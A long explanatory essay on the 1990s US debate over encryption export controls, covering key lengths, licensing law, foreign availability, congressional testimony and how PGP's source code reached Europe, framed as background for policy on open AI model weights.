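# Foreign availability of strong cryptography in the 1990s export control debate, and what it implies for open AI model weights

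## American controls on encryption and the meaning of foreign availability

During the 1990s the United States government treated most encryption as a weapon for purposes of export. An American company could sell encryption software to anyone at home but needed a license to sell it abroad, and licenses for general-purpose products with strong encryption were hard to get. Meanwhile, programmers and companies in other countries were writing comparable software. Critics argued that this made the controls pointless, since a customer in Frankfurt who could not buy from an American supplier would buy from someone else. Officials answered that people did not necessarily use the products that were on sale.

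Export law calls the critics' point *foreign availability*, meaning that buyers can get a controlled item from non-US sources in enough quantity, and of comparable quality, to make the control ineffective. Much of the dispute concerned the gap between foreign availability and *foreign use*, which is how far people abroad actually ran strong encryption. The question has returned with AI models that developers release as *open weights*, which are trained numerical parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. One state may restrict such models while developers in a friendly state without such a rule keep publishing them.

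### Keys and how long it takes to find them

Encryption turns a readable message into apparent noise, which can be turned back with a key. In the ciphers at the center of the export debate, sender and recipient share one secret key, a number written as a string of bits (ones and zeros). The number of bits is the key length. Public-key systems, in which the owner publishes one of a pair of keys and keeps the other private, need much longer keys. *Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls* (Denning and Baugh, 1999) describes rules that paired a 56-bit secret key with public keys of up to 1,024 bits. The figures 40, 56 and 128 below refer to secret keys.

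Someone who intercepts a message without having the key can try every key in turn. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so each added bit doubles the work. To turn that into time one needs a speed, and EFF (1999), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, supplied a good one for the period: 245 billion keys per second, which its purpose-built machine and nearly 100,000 ordinary computers reached together in January 1999. At that rate a search of every key would take as long as this:

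| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 2^40, about 1.1 trillion | 4.5 seconds |
| 56 bits | 2^56, about 72 quadrillion | 3.4 days |
| 64 bits | 2^64, about 18 quintillion | 2.4 years |
| 128 bits | 2^128, about 3.4 × 10^38 | 4.4 × 10^19 years |

On average, a search finds the right key after trying half of the possible keys. Going from 40 to 56 bits multiplies the work by 65,536, but a full search is still practical. A full search of 128-bit keys would take 44 billion years even on a machine a billion times faster than the one of 1999.

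None of this was secret, but for most of the decade it was only a calculation. In January 1997 RSA Data Security, an American encryption company, offered prizes to anyone who could find the keys to a set of messages, some of them encrypted with RC5, a cipher that works with keys of different lengths. In *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, Goldberg (1997), a graduate student at Berkeley, announced that he had found the key to the 40-bit RC5 message in just under three and a half hours. The message read, "This is why you should use a longer key." He had used about 250 idle workstations, which together tested 100 billion keys an hour and would have taken eleven hours to try every 40-bit key.

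Two weeks later, Germano Caronni, a graduate student in Switzerland, found the 48-bit key after 312 hours, using 3,500 computers (Neumann 1997, *48-bit RC5 code broken*). Volunteers of the network distributed.net found the 56-bit RC5 key in October 1997 after 250 days, as they recount in *Project RC5*. Their search for a 64-bit key then took 1,757 days and ended in July 2002.

The 56-bit cipher that mattered commercially was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had adopted in 1977 and which banks and other businesses used worldwide. A team led by Rocke Verser of Colorado found a DES key in 96 days in 1997. Distributed.net took 41 days in February 1998 (39 by another count). In July 1998, EFF found one in 56 hours with a single machine that had cost less than $250,000 and tested more than 88 billion keys per second. In January 1999, EFF's machine and Distributed.net's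 volunteers together cut the record to 22 hours and 15 minutes. That result was partly lucky, since Tech Monitor reported that the key turned up after 24 percent of the possibilities. An average search at the January speed would have taken about 41 hours.

These records set only an upper limit on what breaking a key required, because the students and volunteers used borrowed machines, while an intelligence agency had a budget for the work. Richard Clayton, a Cambridge researcher who kept a list of key searches, included a paper design for a $1 million machine that would find one DES key every three and a half hours. What the American or any other government had built is not public, but at least one had probably done better than a nonprofit with $250,000.

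Key length also sets only an upper limit on security. Goldberg's research group had made headlines in 1995 by finding a major security flaw in Netscape's web browser, and a flaw in a program can let an attacker in without any search for the key. In the 1990s debate, "strong encryption" therefore described only whether a product's keys were too long to find by trying them all. In practice, this meant keys above 40 bits at first and above 56 bits by the end of the decade.

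### The licensing system to 1998

The controls rested on the Arms Export Control Act, under which the President draws up a Munitions List of military items and the State Department licenses their export. Most encryption was on that list, alongside weapons. *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls*, a 1996 guide by the practicing export lawyers Altman and McGlone, cites Category XIII, which covered any cryptographic software capable of keeping information secret. "Export" was defined just as broadly. It included carrying the software abroad on a floppy disk and transferring controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States.

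The State Department issued the licenses, but according to Altman and McGlone, it relied "almost entirely" on the National Security Agency (NSA) to determine which products needed a license and on what terms they could have one. NSA had the technical knowledge, but its job was to intercept and decipher foreign communications, and every strong encryption product sold abroad would make that harder.

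In the early 1990s the State Department transferred nine types of encryption from this regime to the Commerce Department, which ran a milder system, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), for goods with both civil and military uses. The nine included cash machines and products that only checked passwords or verified that nobody had altered a message. Eligibility depended on the encryption's function, not its strength, though officials tended to ask questions when a simple device contained an unusually powerful cipher.

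For everything else, 40 bits became the working limit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the State Department's general policy was to allow exports of commercial encryption with 40-bit keys. Mass-market software, the kind that shops sell to anyone, could move to the Commerce Department's control through an expedited procedure. Some DES software could also be exported to banks and to subsidiaries that American firms controlled. Altman and McGlone list as misconceptions both that 40-bit products needed no license and that products with longer keys could never get one. Still, the encryption that American firms could readily sell to ordinary foreign customers was weak enough for a graduate student to break in less than a day.

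The Clinton administration changed the export control system in late 1996. Vice President Gore announced the policy on October 1, the President signed an executive order on November 15, and on December 30 the Commerce Department published the rule that gave it control over exports of all encryption except items designed for military use. The Justice Department gained a vote on export decisions. The change of agency made less difference than one might expect, because many of the old conditions still applied. The new policy also let firms export more freely if they supported *key recovery*, a design that lets a third party, and through it the government, obtain the key to encrypted data. A firm could export key-recovery products of any key length after a single review. Until January 1, 1999, it could also export 56-bit products without key recovery if it committed to developing key recovery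 and submitted a business plan for doing so.

The same rule covered know-how as well as products. Americans now needed a license to knowingly help foreigners develop or manufacture the controlled kinds of encryption abroad, according to the Commerce Department's *Encryption (Section 742.15)*. This requirement targeted foreign supply itself, though it could only affect the part that depended on American help.

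The administration then made more exceptions. In May 1997 it let banks send home-banking software of any key length to customers worldwide. In September 1998 it stopped requiring a key-recovery plan for 56-bit exports. Two months earlier, EFF, a small nonprofit, had publicly broken a 56-bit key with its DES machine. The September changes also allowed exports of any key length to foreign subsidiaries of American firms and, in approved countries, to insurers, health organizations and online merchants for particular purposes. For other foreign customers, products above 56 bits without key recovery generally still needed an individual license until the new rules of January 2000.

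In fiscal year 1998 the Commerce Department received 1,753 license applications for encryption, approved 1,575, returned 165 without action and denied only 13. I would not infer much about how tight the rules were from these figures, because a firm had little reason to apply for a license it expected NSA to oppose, and the figures leave out every product that a firm weakened or never built because of the rules.

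### What the government never restricted

Throughout the decade, Americans could make, sell and use encryption of any strength at home, and they could import it. Denning and Baugh state both points for September 1999 and add that exports to Canada needed no license. A bank in Chicago could therefore buy a 128-bit product from a European firm without seeking permission. An American firm that wanted to sell an equivalent product to a bank in Europe had to fit one of the exceptions or apply for a license. Because sending an item out of the country in any manner counted as an export, the Chicago bank faced the same restriction if it wanted to send its European program back to Europe.

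Altman and McGlone observe that NSA had no power over domestic use of encryption, and that export licensing was its only effective means of limiting the encryption that people deployed overseas. Licensing did not cover products developed overseas, so its effectiveness depended on how good those products were and how many people had them.

### The statutory test of foreign availability

Congress addressed foreign availability long before it became an issue for encryption. The Export Administration Act of 1979 barred the President from controlling exports of goods or technology that he determined to be available without restriction outside the United States, in significant quantities and comparable in quality to American ones. In 1985 Congress changed "significant" to "sufficient" and added the key qualification "so as to render the controls ineffective in achieving their purposes." A parallel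 provision on national security controls required the Secretary of Commerce to review foreign supply continually and to stop requiring a license for any item found to be "available in fact" in sufficient quantity and quality.

The President could override either result by determining that the absence of controls would harm national security. For national security controls, he then had to open negotiations with the supplying countries to eliminate the foreign supply, and the Secretary had to publish the decision, its basis and its estimated economic cost. Congress required an exporter's claim that foreigners sold the same thing to be backed by reliable evidence, such as physical examination, expert opinion or intelligence.

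The Commerce Department spelled out the terms in rules of 1996 that are still on the books, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*:

- An item is *available in fact* to a country if somebody produces it there or the country can obtain it from a third one. For friendly countries there is a catch: an item ordinarily does not count if buyers can get it only under license from a government that controls it in cooperation with the United States.
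- A *sufficient quantity* is the amount that would make the American control ineffective. For a hostile country, this is the amount that meets its military needs.
- *Comparable quality* covers function, technological approach, performance, maintainability and service life, along with anything else relevant to the purpose of the control.

These criteria fit machine tools better than software. A claimant was supposed to submit catalogs, production figures and sales, because a foreign factory that makes ten lathes a year cannot equip an army. But anyone with one copy of an encryption program can make a million, so almost any foreign program would meet the quantity requirement. The quality requirement is harder to apply. Congress wrote "comparable" in one provision and "sufficient" in the other, and an encryption program could meet one standard without meeting the other. A clumsy foreign program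 with a 128-bit key might be a far worse product than its American rival and still be sufficient to prevent NSA from reading the messages it encrypts.

The requirement that the control be *ineffective* can make the extent of foreign use relevant, depending on the purpose of the controls. If they were meant to deny strong encryption to a determined adversary, a single good foreign product defeated them. But if they were meant to keep most ordinary foreign traffic readable, even a large number of foreign products did not defeat them when hardly anyone installed those products. The statute does not settle which purpose counts, and both sides of the encryption debate could cite its language in their favor.

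The foreign availability test was slow even for ordinary goods. GAO's *Export Controls* (1988), a review by Congress's auditors, found that Commerce spent an average of 16 months on a case, although the Act had envisioned 90 days. Some unfinished cases had been open for up to 47 months, and Commerce was reluctant to publish a finding without the Defense Department's agreement.

The foreign availability test did not apply to encryption on the Munitions List. The Export Administration Act governed the Commerce Department's controls, and its section 17 left all other export laws unchanged. The Arms Export Control Act, which authorized the Munitions List, had no such test. Even if an exporter proved that foreign shops sold an equivalent product, the State Department had no legal duty to consider the evidence. The exporter also could not ask a court to take the product off the list, because the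 law barred judicial review of decisions to designate items as munitions.

At the end of 1996, control of encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department, whose regulations included a foreign availability test. The 1979 Act behind those regulations had lapsed in August 1994, but the department's compilation *Principal Statutory Authority for the Export Administration Regulations* (2001) records that the President had kept them in force under emergency powers. The move would have subjected encryption to a foreign availability test for the first time, but the executive order that transferred the products also excluded them from the test. The exclusion was still in the department's rules in June 2026.

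## Three positions on the controls in the 1990s

No statute obliged the State Department to consider foreign supply when it licensed encryption, so critics of the controls took their argument to Congress. Stephen Walker presented a detailed version to a House trade subcommittee in October 1993 (Walker 1993). He ran Trusted Information Systems, a computer security firm with 85 employees, and spoke for the Software Publishers Association, the main trade body for personal computer software. He had also worked for the Defense Department for 22 years, some of them at NSA. He accepted that the government should go on listening to its adversaries, but argued that the export controls no longer helped it do so and had become expensive for everyone else.

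### The case against the controls

Walker argued that software had made encryption cheap and easy to copy. He expected the government to be able to read less foreign traffic each year whether it kept the controls, dropped them or outlawed encryption at home. He compared the problem to stealth aircraft. The government could require every plane to carry a radar reflector, but the pilots it most wanted to catch would be unlikely to comply.

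Walker then turned to foreign supply. He kept hearing that foreign encryption products did not exist, that customers could not buy them or that they were inferior. His association had counted 264 foreign products by the day of the hearing. Its researchers had also ordered file encryption programs from companies in Israel, Britain, Denmark and Germany, and a Russian program through a British distributor. Everything arrived within days, and Walker judged the DES programs first rate. To find out whether customers elsewhere got something worse, the team tried to order a British program from the manufacturer's distributor in Bahrain. The distributor could not sell outside his territory, but he told them that everything he sold shipped directly from England.

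These purchases prove less than Walker claimed. Every package went to an American buyer, and the German ones came from distributors in Virginia and Connecticut. Walker was, as he said himself, conjecturing that the same firms could ship as freely to most other countries. A quick delivery to Maryland also does not show how many people abroad had installed such a program. Officials had already raised this last point in July 1993, when a government representative told a federal advisory board on which Walker sat that the availability of foreign products alone was not enough, and that the government needed an assessment of their effect on the market.

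Walker replied that in similar cases the Commerce Department required only proof that foreign products existed. He slightly understated the statutory test, which required more than that, though market share was not one of its criteria. He also suspected that officials would ask for more evidence no matter how much they were given.

People could also get around the controls without foreign programs, so the controls mainly restricted companies that obeyed the law. Americans could buy strong encryption in a shop, and pirates copied American software worldwide. At a hearing of the House Committee on International Relations (1997), Representative Sam Gejdenson asked Robert Litt, a senior official in the Justice Department's Criminal Division, whether a terrorist could buy encryption at an American computer store and send it to accomplices abroad by modem. Litt agreed that a terrorist willing to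 break the law could do so.

The industry's next premise was that these companies were losing business. Walker's best evidence came from his own firm, which had written an email program, Trusted Mail, that used DES. The British Ministry of Defence was interested, but the firm could not export the program even to a close ally's military. It got approval to export a 40-bit version but found no customer, foreign or American, who would accept so short a key. Its new British office eventually hired British scientists to write the program again from the same public specifications. Walker believed he could import the result into the United States, although he could not have exported the original to Britain. If he was right, the controls had moved some programming jobs to Britain without keeping the product from anyone.

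Walker admitted that he had only anecdotes for the rest of the industry, with single losses ranging from a $400,000 contract to a $60 million sale. Companies rarely disclosed the business they lost, and foreign customers who knew that American firms could not supply DES had stopped asking. Such losses are plausible, though, because a multinational wants one encryption system for all its offices, so an American supplier that cannot serve the Frankfurt office may lose the Chicago office too. One German firm with a new American subsidiary chose a German system because the American bidder would have needed about six months to get a license. Encryption was also often a small part of a large system, and a customer who could not get that part might buy the whole system elsewhere.

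The export controls also weakened security for users in the United States. Few software companies wanted to write a strong version for Americans and a weak one for export, so many left strong encryption out of their products. Americans were free to buy it, but could not get it in the programs they normally used, which left American companies and individuals open to industrial spies.

This argument is strong but awkward for the people who made it, because it assumes that ordinary users rarely seek out encryption and depend on whatever their software already contains. If that is true in the United States, it is presumably true in other countries, so a long list of foreign encryption products does not show that many foreigners were using them.

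Civil libertarians wanted the same remedy as the software firms but had a further reason for it. Jerry Berman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told the House Committee on International Relations that police authority and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, both end at the border. Internet messages constantly cross borders, and neither American police nor American courts could protect them abroad, so protecting them required encryption. Berman saw the debate as a dispute between two views of how to make the network secure, rather than between privacy and security.

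The same groups fought the administration's attempts to build government access into encryption. The first attempt was Clipper, a 1993 plan for a chip that would encrypt telephone calls with keys that two government offices held in escrow. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Walker (1994) estimated what Clipper would achieve if buying it was voluntary. Americans had about 500 million telephones, and he thought 250,000 secure ones, or 0.05 percent of the total, was a reasonable sales forecast. He assumed 5,000 wiretaps a year, so if the people under surveillance bought secure telephones at the same rate as everyone else, the police would encounter a Clipper telephone 2.5 times a year. The two escrow offices would cost $6 million a year to run, or $2.4 million for each of those wiretaps.

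Walker intended this as an argument against Clipper, and it is a good one. But he forecast 0.05 percent because he believed that hardly anyone would buy a secure telephone, even at $50. Walker was a leading critic of the export controls, yet the government's defense of them depended on much the same observation, that people might not buy strong encryption even when it was on sale.

### The agencies' case for defaults and delay

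The officials who defended the policy in May 1997 made several concessions. William Crowell, the deputy director of NSA, agreed that foreign companies were selling good encryption products. Litt told the House Committee on International Relations that some encryption in circulation was far beyond the government's ability to break, and that it was always easier to lengthen a key than to build a computer that could find it. He also said law enforcement wanted strong encryption to spread because it prevented crime.

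Litt worried about encryption that the government could never open. A court could authorize a wiretap on a drug trafficker, but the police would hear only noise. He said that police with a warrant but no key can break down the door of a locked house, but have no similar way into encrypted files. The problem also affected thousands of state and local police forces, which had no supercomputers. Decryption that took weeks would be of little use to officers looking for a kidnapped child.

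Officials thought they could still act because strong encryption products were on sale abroad but not yet widely used. The Commerce Department had studied foreign supply with NSA in 1995 and found the claims of wide availability inaccurate. In testimony later in 1997, it acknowledged that the number of strong products was growing but said it did not yet see widespread foreign use of encryption. It added that it had heard predictions of grievous losses to American firms since at least 1990 and that these did not seem to have come true. However, the department said precise figures were hard to come by, and it based its view of foreign use on observing the market rather than on measurements.

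Litt argued that people abroad, including those with something to hide, would leave good encryption unused out of convenience. Everyone knew that the police could tap telephones, he said, yet criminals went on using them. They would likewise use whatever encryption became standard, because it would be available and easy to use.

Crowell gave a more technical answer. In a public-key system, anyone can publish a key and claim that it belongs to a bank, and a thief who does this can read whatever customers encrypt with that key. Users therefore need a trusted body to certify whose key is whose, directories of keys, and a procedure for canceling stolen ones. Crowell called this a key management infrastructure. Without it, he said, a web browser with 128-bit encryption provided very little security, because the user knew that the connection was encrypted but not who was at the other end. A small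 group of criminals could exchange keys among themselves, but to use a bank or do business on the open market, they would have to join the same infrastructure as everyone else. The administration hoped that this infrastructure would include key recovery.

Tom Parenty, a former NSA employee who spoke for the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, did not think this would help the police much. He argued that clever criminals would add their own encryption to their messages, whatever the standard was. When criminals dealt with legitimate businesses, investigators could already get the records from the business with a warrant. Foolish criminals would go on renting trucks in their own names. He was partly joking in this last point, but with it he dismissed the case that worried Litt most, the ordinary criminal who becomes hard to investigate only because his software now encrypts everything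 automatically.

American firms mattered so much to the agencies because they supplied most of the software into which encryption could be built. Parenty put their share of the world market above 70 percent. If they built strong encryption without key recovery into word processors, databases and email programs, people all over the world would start using it without deciding to. Otherwise, anyone who wanted it had to find and install a separate program and persuade everyone they wrote to to do the same. Even Walker, testifying again in 1997, said that PGP, a well-known encryption program, had "been around forever" but that nobody had integrated it into the products most people bought. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department's under secretary for export administration, called export controls virtually the only instrument that let countries pursue their own encryption policies. The administration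 had promised not to restrict encryption at home, so export controls were its only way to influence what American firms built.

All this is a good argument for delay. Even if foreign products were bound to win eventually, most foreign traffic would stay readable for as long as the common products had weak encryption. Gejdenson put roughly this to the witnesses, saying that they were piling sandbags against a rising river and thought any time they gained was worth it. Litt disagreed. He said nobody could pile sandbags fast enough, and that the goal was an international standard of key recovery, so that unbreakable encryption would not become the norm.

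His answer changes when delay was useful. Every day of delay helped if the aim was to keep reading messages, but if the aim was a world standard, delay helped only if key recovery became common before the controls gave way. The public case for the controls therefore depended on a forecast of what customers would buy.

Reinsch told the House Committee on International Relations that the market was already moving toward key recovery. He cited as evidence 24 companies that had submitted plans for key-recovery products in the first months of the new policy. But companies had to submit such a plan to export 56-bit products without key recovery, so these 24 may only have wanted to export those products. Parenty's employer, the database company Sybase, had also submitted a plan. It covered stored data but not communications, because Sybase saw no demand for recovering those.

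That distinction was a serious problem for the policy, because the police and NSA intercept messages in transit. A company will pay for a spare key to its archives, since losing the only key means losing the archives, but it can usually resend a message if the key is lost. Businesses were therefore likely to adopt key recovery for their files, which investigators could often get with a warrant anyway, and to reject it for the communications that the agencies most wanted to read.

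Foreign governments were the other difficulty. Reinsch admitted that controls by the United States alone would eventually do the damage their critics predicted. He wanted other countries to adopt similar controls, and Crowell warned that dropping the American ones would undermine the talks. Representative Brad Sherman compared the plan to drawing to an inside straight in poker. He said that getting most countries to join was no use when a single holdout could get rich selling unrestricted encryption to the whole world. Litt disagreed that every country had to join, because he expected products with key recovery to be better and few customers to look for products without it. His reply again relied on the forecast about customers, and Sherman said that none of the people who wrote to him wanted to entrust the government with a key.

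Walker had moved some way toward the government's position by this time. In 1993 he had asked Congress to allow exports of DES, but now he told the committee that abolishing export controls was unwise and unnecessary. He favored key recovery in which each company held its own spare keys, and he pointed to an alliance of about 60 firms working on it. His company had permission to export strong encryption on these terms to Royal Dutch Shell, so he had a commercial reason to like the compromise. He also gave a political reason. An earlier bill to loosen the controls had failed, and he expected the same forces to defeat the new one.

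### The National Research Council's case for gradual relaxation

The National Research Council, the research arm of the American national academies, published *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) after Congress asked for independent advice. In Senate testimony of the same title, Dam (1997), the law professor who chaired the study committee, describes its 16 members as a mix of computer scientists, intelligence and law enforcement experts, civil liberties specialists, and people from companies that sold or used encryption. Thirteen of them received clearances and examined the secret evidence. They agreed unanimously that the public could debate the policy sensibly without it. This undercut a common defense of the controls, that anyone who knew what the NSA knew would support them.

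The committee agreed with the industry about the long run. It held that wide private use of encryption was inevitable, in the United States and abroad, because export controls could slow the spread of products but could not contain the knowledge behind them. It agreed more with the government about the past, finding that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" on how fast encryption spread. They had worked reasonably well on American hardware, though software was harder to control. Foreign customers kept buying American software despite its weak encryption because they liked its other features.

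The committee thought that as more customers came to need real security, good features would no longer make up for a weak cipher, and foreign suppliers could move in. It feared this for economic reasons and because of the effect on NSA. The government could study American encryption products much more easily than foreign ones, and foreign governments might pressure their own companies to sell weak encryption to American firms. The US government could also use export rules to influence encryption abroad only as long as foreigners bought American products. The committee therefore argued, as neither the industry nor the agencies quite had, that overly strict controls could destroy the market position that made them effective.

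The committee recommended that the government relax the controls progressively but keep some of them. It reasoned that encryption was still a critical military technology with few substitutes, and that the remaining controls would limit the short-term loss of intelligence, let officials see the effect of each relaxation before trying another, and "buy time" for the agencies to adjust. This is the argument for delay that Litt declined to make, except that the committee wanted the agencies to use the time to prepare for widespread encryption. *Policy Options for the Future* (1996), a separate chapter of the National Research Council study, also gives reasons to doubt that ending the controls would guarantee American firms the foreign sales they hoped for, partly because customers take time to fit new products into existing systems.

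The most concrete recommendation was to make 56-bit DES easy to export. The committee's reasoning had to satisfy both customers and NSA, and it went roughly as follows:

- Customers had made up their minds that 40 bits was weak. When they compared two versions of a program, they treated the stronger one as normal and the weaker one as defective, even though 40-bit encryption, if everyone used it, would have been a real improvement on none.
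- Most threats to a company came from insiders, individuals and small organizations, which could not manage a search of 56-bit keys. The committee expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade.
- DES had been through twenty years of public examination, and nobody had found a practical shortcut. Any company could use it without a fee, and buyers knew the name. Many foreign products used it as well, so American ones would no longer look inferior.
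- If American firms could sell DES, many foreign customers would settle for it. If they could not, foreign firms might fill the gap with ciphers much harder to break. For NSA, a world that ran on American DES was the better of the two.

The committee acknowledged that raising the limit from 40 to 56 bits would make intelligence work harder, because the agencies would be less likely to decrypt a message once they had found it. The change would add little to the difficulty of finding messages. Much intelligence work consisted of picking out interesting messages from a huge volume of unencrypted traffic, and this would become vastly harder if most traffic were encrypted at any strength. But many of the most interesting targets would not have bought American encryption under any rules, and after twenty years the agencies at least knew DES well.

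It also attached conditions. Products had to prevent users from applying DES several times to get a stronger cipher. Manufacturers had to give the government full technical specifications, including source code if necessary, under a promise of secrecy. In a well-designed system, these details do not help anyone read a message, because the security lies in the key. The government was to raise the limit from time to time as computers improved.

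The National Research Council made a separate proposal for encryption stronger than 56 bits. Companies on an approved list could buy these products if they kept them within their own business and agreed to hand over readable text in response to a lawful request. They could choose how to meet such requests, and could hold spare keys themselves instead of using an outside agent. The State Department would approve other applications unless it had a good reason to refuse. Embargoed countries would remain excluded.

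The weakest part of the committee's argument was its estimate of how long DES would last. The committee thought that only highly motivated and well-funded organizations could search 56-bit keys in the next ten years, but EFF's machine did so two years later. The argument still holds up, because the committee also proposed that the limit rise with computing power. But the government would have had to raise the limit almost at once, and the committee complained that policy moved far more slowly than the market.

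The committee was also skeptical of key recovery, the basis of the administration's policy. Dam told the Senate that the technology was promising but unproven, that people with the most to hide would be motivated to get around it, and that it was much less useful for national security than for law enforcement. The committee wanted the government to try key recovery on its own systems first and let companies choose whether to adopt it.

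Both sides nevertheless claimed that the report supported them. Crowell told the House hearing in 1997 that the new rules allowed exports of 56-bit DES, as the council had recommended. But those rules also came with a time limit and a key-recovery commitment, which the council had not asked for. Humphrey Polanen of Sun Microsystems, who spoke for another trade association, said at the same hearing that the council had recommended against restricting exports of strong encryption. The council had in fact recommended fewer restrictions and said explicitly that some should stay.

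### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement among the industry, the agencies and the council was about facts. They also disagreed about how much intelligence it was acceptable to lose to protect privacy, which no survey could have settled.

Walker's argument depended on a substantial foreign supply. If the products on his association's list were obscure, poor or hard to buy outside a few countries, American controls did keep strong encryption from many people, and customers had no alternative to American products. The officials' argument depended less on the size of the supply, since they had already conceded that good foreign products existed. Even so, Reinsch told the House Committee on International Relations that the administration and its critics differed over how far the technology had spread. The council's position depended more on the trend in foreign supply, because it was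 trying to judge how soon foreign suppliers could threaten American ones.

Foreign use of encryption is harder to interpret than foreign supply. If foreign encryption had been widely used abroad, that would have hurt the agencies' case and helped the industry's, by showing that the controls had failed and that American firms were losing customers. Low use would have weakened the claims about lost sales, but it would not have proved the controls effective. People abroad may have gone without strong encryption because American firms could not build it into their software, or because they did not much want it and would have gone without it under any export policy. The Commerce Department's statement that it did not see widespread use fits both explanations. To tell them apart, one would need to know whether foreign customers used strong encryption when it came with a product they already wanted.

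The administration had admitted that it could not succeed alone, so the attitude of other governments mattered most to it. Walker had found that companies in Britain, Germany, Denmark and Israel could ship DES to him with little or no delay, and he took this to mean that their governments would not follow the American example. Officials thought that these governments had the same trouble with terrorists and drug cartels as the United States and would come to agree with it. When Gejdenson asked in May 1997 which countries had entered into agreements, Reinsch cited a French law, a British proposal and plans for more meetings.

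## How strong encryption software was published outside the United States

Some of the foreign encryption programs that officials and critics argued about were American programs copied abroad, legally or illegally. Foreign programmers wrote others from public mathematics and specifications. The difference matters for judging the controls, because a license requirement can at least slow the export of an existing program, but it cannot stop a programmer in Brisbane from writing his own.

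### How PGP left the country

The best-known American program to spread abroad was Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which encrypts email and files. Philip Zimmermann, a consultant in Colorado, wrote it in the first half of 1991 and sent it to two friends on June 5. Zimmermann (2001) recalls in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* that one of them posted it to Peacenet, a service that political activists all over the world could reach. The other uploaded it to bulletin boards around the country and to Usenet, a system of discussion groups whose servers passed messages on to one another. Zimmermann had asked for a "US only" label on the Usenet posting, believing it controlled where the servers sent the program, but the label was only advisory and the servers ignored it.

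Posting PGP on Usenet for Americans in practice also sent it abroad, which required a license. People in other countries began downloading it almost immediately, according to *Popularity Overseas Of Encryption Code Has the U.S. Worried*, a Wall Street Journal article (Bulkeley, 1994). Zimmermann told the newspaper that he had neither sent the program overseas nor posted it himself. When he said this, a federal grand jury was examining whether he had broken the export laws, and his lawyer said he could face up to 51 months in prison. The government dropped the case in 1996.

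Much of PGP had been written abroad by the time version 2.0 came out in September 1992, fifteen months after the first release. Lankester (1992), in *PGP 2.0 Announcement*, credits the new version to a team in Europe and New Zealand, with design guidance from Zimmermann. Two team members released it from Amsterdam and New Zealand, and anyone could download it from a server in Italy. Lankester says the work was done abroad because of a patent. PGP used RSA, a public-key method whose patent was valid only in the United States, and the patent holders had threatened to sue Zimmermann if he distributed the program again. Europeans could use RSA without permission, so the programming might well have moved abroad even without export controls.

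### Source code as books

PGP 5.0 left the United States twice in 1997. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) offered it free to Americans on a web page that tried to block foreign downloads, but a copy soon turned up on a Dutch server, as The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported. The other copy was exported legally as a set of books.

Strong encryption software could be published outside the United States because the export rules exempted print. Hecker (2000), in *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)*, explains that anyone could export a printed book of encryption source code. The same text on a diskette or CD-ROM still needed a license, even if the public could already get it free. Hecker attributes the exemption to the First Amendment's protection of printed material. The courts were left to decide whether the Constitution also protected the electronic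 version.

PGP Inc. published the source code in mid-June 1997, in 12 volumes and about 6,000 pages. Ståle Schumacher, a Norwegian who ran an international PGP website, bought the books with other activists and had them brought to Norway. They planned to scan every page, turn the images back into text with character-recognition software, and compile the result into a working program. A single wrong character could ruin the program, so the teams recruited proofreaders outside the United States. According to *New PGP signatures* (Green, 1997), each proofreader got 100 pages and needed only a computer that could run the error-checking programs.

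Every line in the books carried a checksum, a short code calculated from the line's characters. After scanning, a computer could recalculate the code and flag any line where the two codes differed. *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (1997), by a proofreader using the pseudonym Antonomasia, describes how miserable the correction work was. The checksums also counted blank space, but a reader could not see on paper how many spaces followed a tab. The recognition software was designed for ordinary prose and turned "cfb", a term for a way of using a cipher, into "cib". It also misread some of the checksums. About 30 percent of the effort went into comments, which help human readers but have no effect on the program. For part of the time the proofreaders had no printed pages to compare against, because somebody had mislaid them.

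The volunteers finished at Hacking in Progress, an open-air festival in the Netherlands. According to Financial Cryptography's *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008), about 20 people at a time worked through the last broken pages over two days, and the upload took place at around three on Sunday morning. That would have been August 10, about eight weeks after the books went on sale. The project's own count was more than 70 people and over 1,000 hours of work, while Antonomasia put the number of volunteers at about 80.

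The next version, PGP 5.5, went much faster. Schumacher and Teun Nijssen, of Tilburg University's computer center, scanned and corrected it by themselves between Christmas 1997 and January 5. Nijssen says in Camphausen's *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading* (1998) that it took them roughly 100 hours. They had a scanner with a 50-page automatic feeder, and the new books had clearer type and visible marks for tabs and extra spaces. A repair program fixed many of the remaining errors. For one troublesome 217-page file, they repeatedly deleted and rescanned the pages with errors until only six needed correcting by hand.

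Schumacher said PGP Inc. had no part in the scanning, and Nijssen said the people doing it would have refused any offer of help. But the company had clearly designed the books for scanners. It had printed a checksum on each line, which is no use to a human reader, and the set for version 5.5 included a volume on setting up the recognition software. All this was lawful, and using the paper exemption delayed the foreign edition of PGP by only about two months in the summer of 1997. That winter, the scanning and correction took less than two weeks.

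A leaked copy of PGP 5.0 was already in the Netherlands, so the books mainly gave Europeans a copy made from legally exported source code. The project described its edition as the first PGP that was completely legal to use outside the United States. This was probably an exaggeration, since the notes to an earlier international version had told users that only the export was illegal and that anyone abroad could use the program afterwards. A company's lawyers might still have preferred the scanned edition.

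Few other software companies could export their programs on paper as PGP Inc. had, because it meant publishing their source code. PGP Inc. published its code anyway so that outsiders could check it for weaknesses, but a company that sold word processors or databases would have let competitors copy its product. The agencies worried most about strong encryption in such common programs, and exporting code on paper did little to spread it to them.

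### Programs written from public specifications

James Massey and Xuejia Lai developed IDEA, the cipher in PGP 2.0, at ETH, a university in Zurich. Because the cipher first appeared outside the United States, an American license requirement could not have delayed its appearance abroad. IDEA has a 128-bit key, and Lankester's announcement cited preliminary evidence that it might resist one powerful line of attack better than DES. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999) reports that at least 54 foreign products used IDEA by 1999.

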